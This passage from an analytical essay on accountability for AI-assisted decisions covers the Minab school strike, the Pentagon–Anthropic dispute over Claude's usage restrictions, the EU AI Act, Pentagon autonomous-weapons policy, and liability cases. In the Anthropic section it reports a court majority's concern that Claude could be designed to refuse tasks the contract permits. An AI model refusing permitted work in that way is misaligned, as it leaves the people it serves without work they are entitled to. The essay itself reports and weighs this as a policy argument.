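| The analyst who noticed the changes | Get the main database corrected | The note went into an unconnected system |
| The DIA | Keep the record current | Analysts reportedly couldn't update everything before the strikes |
| Central Command's targeting staff | Compare the record with recent images | Little time, and reported reliance on Maven |
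| Military lawyers | Question whether the target was lawful | A review based on the same old record wouldn't have revealed the error |
| The civilian-harm team | Map the civilians around the target | Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners didn't involve it |
| Palantir | Build a check for old intelligence | The contracts reportedly left data quality to the government |
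| Political leaders and senior commanders | Allow more time and keep the civilian-harm staff | They wanted an overwhelming first day |

The people in the table aren't equally to blame. The analyst at least wrote the problem down. The targeting staff had a clear professional duty to check. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept that the first images and intelligence on a target are "just the start" and that a targeter has to corroborate them. But the leaders in the last row shaped the conditions in which everyone else worked. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, according to officials with direct knowledge of the matter, though they couldn't say whether a review by such a team would have raised questions about the site.

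None of these failures depended on a machine that nobody could understand. The wrong entry was in a database that people could read, and the school was visible in commercial satellite images. Minab is therefore a poor example of Matthias's gap and a much better one of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in active responsibility, because several groups could have made the check and each had some reason to leave it to another.

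### Blame, crime and explanation after Minab

The strike could have been unlawful without anyone having committed a crime. Just Security argues that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and that relying on years-old data about a fixed building visible from space is hard to reconcile with that duty. A war crime is harder to prove, because under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would generally have to show intent and knowledge. The United States isn't a party to the treaty.

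Just Security considers *dereliction of duty*, an offence under US military law, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would need to show only that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and at least negligently failed to perform it. But the charge applies only to uniformed service members, not to Hegseth, civilian analysts or Palantir's employees. It also requires a failure by a specific person. The people easiest to charge may therefore be fairly junior officers, who could take the blame for decisions made above them.

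UN investigators went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and saying the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Their finding isn't binding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* counts reckless violations as war crimes as well as deliberate ones, so part of the disagreement is about which mental state the law requires. CNN's report of ignored warnings could be evidence of recklessness, but a general warning that a record is old is weaker evidence than a specific warning that the building is a school.

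The Pentagon still owes an explanation, whoever is to blame. Officials said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Both houses of Congress had draft provisions to force the report's release, and the House version would require it to reach the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon should say whether the United States accepts responsibility, even if it reasonably keeps some information about targeting methods secret.

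### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on use

A developer that knows where its system is unreliable could try to use a contract to stop customers from extending it to those tasks. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon over its Claude models, and the resulting dispute has led to two conflicting court rulings.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used special versions of Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

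Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. A developer is well placed to make this argument, because it concerns the limits of what its system has been validated to do. His case on surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information than the user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a political judgement, and a software company has no special authority to make it.

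The Pentagon argued that the government decides how to fight and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a commander can't renegotiate a contract in the middle of an operation. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. However, it may be lawful to use a model for a task that it does badly, and the phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't require anyone to test the model first.

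On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. It also found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into its models once they were in a national security system. The court stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

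In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that its motives didn't matter. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

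The courts' factual findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon is already running, and its usage policy is a contract that it can't enforce technically. But it trains each new model, and that training affects what the model will refuse to do.

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, including by the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's argument that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18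 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

If the Pentagon may use a model for anything lawful, it should also be responsible for testing each new use. The developer can't be, because it can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. But a developer that knows of a weakness and doesn't disclose it would still share the blame. By telling the Pentagon what it thought Claude couldn't do reliably, Anthropic made it harder for the Pentagon to claim later that it hadn't known.

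### The EU's rule on changing a system's purpose

Under Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes "high-risk" legally becomes the system's *provider*, the party with the main duties of testing, documentation and risk management. The rule also covers general-purpose models. If a bank takes a chatbot sold for drafting letters and uses it to decide which people are creditworthy, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, the bank becomes the provider. The original developer must give the new provider the necessary information and help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

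This rule is sensible when a developer has tested a system for one task and a buyer wants to use it for another, but it applies only if the new use counts as high-risk. Economic forecasting isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so a central bank could start using a chatbot to forecast inflation without becoming its provider. Someone also has to notice that the purpose has changed, which is unlikely when staff gradually start relying on a tool for something new.

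The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The largest gap in the Act is its exclusion of systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore adapt a general-purpose model to propose targets without taking on a provider's duties. If a police force later adopted the same system, the Act would apply.

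### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. That version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't necessarily have to approve each shot. People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them.

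The directive helps establish who is responsible because it assigns duties to particular roles before anything goes wrong. But it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven recommends targets that people then approve, so it probably falls outside the requirement for senior review. An army could go from using AI to label trucks in video to using it to propose a thousand targets a day without triggering that review, even if automation bias led operators to approve nearly every target.

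The directive is also an internal policy, not a statute. Officials can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and victims of a strike can't sue on the grounds that someone ignored it.

### Liability for weather warnings and military errors

People harmed by a bad public weather forecast in the United States can rarely recover money from the government. In 1980 several fishermen drowned in a storm off the coast of Massachusetts that the National Weather Service hadn't predicted. A trial judge ruled that the government had been negligent over a broken weather buoy and awarded damages to the fishermen's families. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court reversed the decision under a rule that protects the government from lawsuits over decisions that involve judgement and policy.

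The same rule would probably protect a decision to adopt an AI weather model, or to give it more weight in a forecast. This immunity makes sense because forecasters who feared lawsuits might issue too many warnings. But it doesn't apply if a binding rule prescribed a specific step and staff failed to take it. An agency that writes down "do not use this model for storm intensity" could therefore face more legal risk than one that writes nothing, which gives agencies a bad incentive to leave such rules unwritten.

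Victims of military errors have even less chance of winning in court. US law excludes claims against the government that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. Relatives of the people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed all the claims. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection covers contractors. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability. Families in Minab would probably also depend on an agreement between governments for compensation.

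### Liability for financial models

Companies don't usually become liable just because a financial forecast turns out wrong. US securities law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Successful claims tend to be about what a company told people. The Zillow lawsuit, for example, concerned the company's statements to investors, not whether its pricing algorithm was good enough.

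The case of the investment manager AXA Rosenberg shows the same distinction more clearly. In 2009 a senior official learned that a coding error had disabled part of the risk control in the firm's investment model. He told colleagues to keep quiet about it, and the firm blamed its poor results on other causes. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, charged the firm with fraud for concealing the error. The firm agreed to pay clients $217 million for their losses and to pay a $25 million penalty.

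This kind of liability gives companies more reason to disclose known errors than to look for new ones, since a company that never tests a model on its new task has no known errors to conceal.
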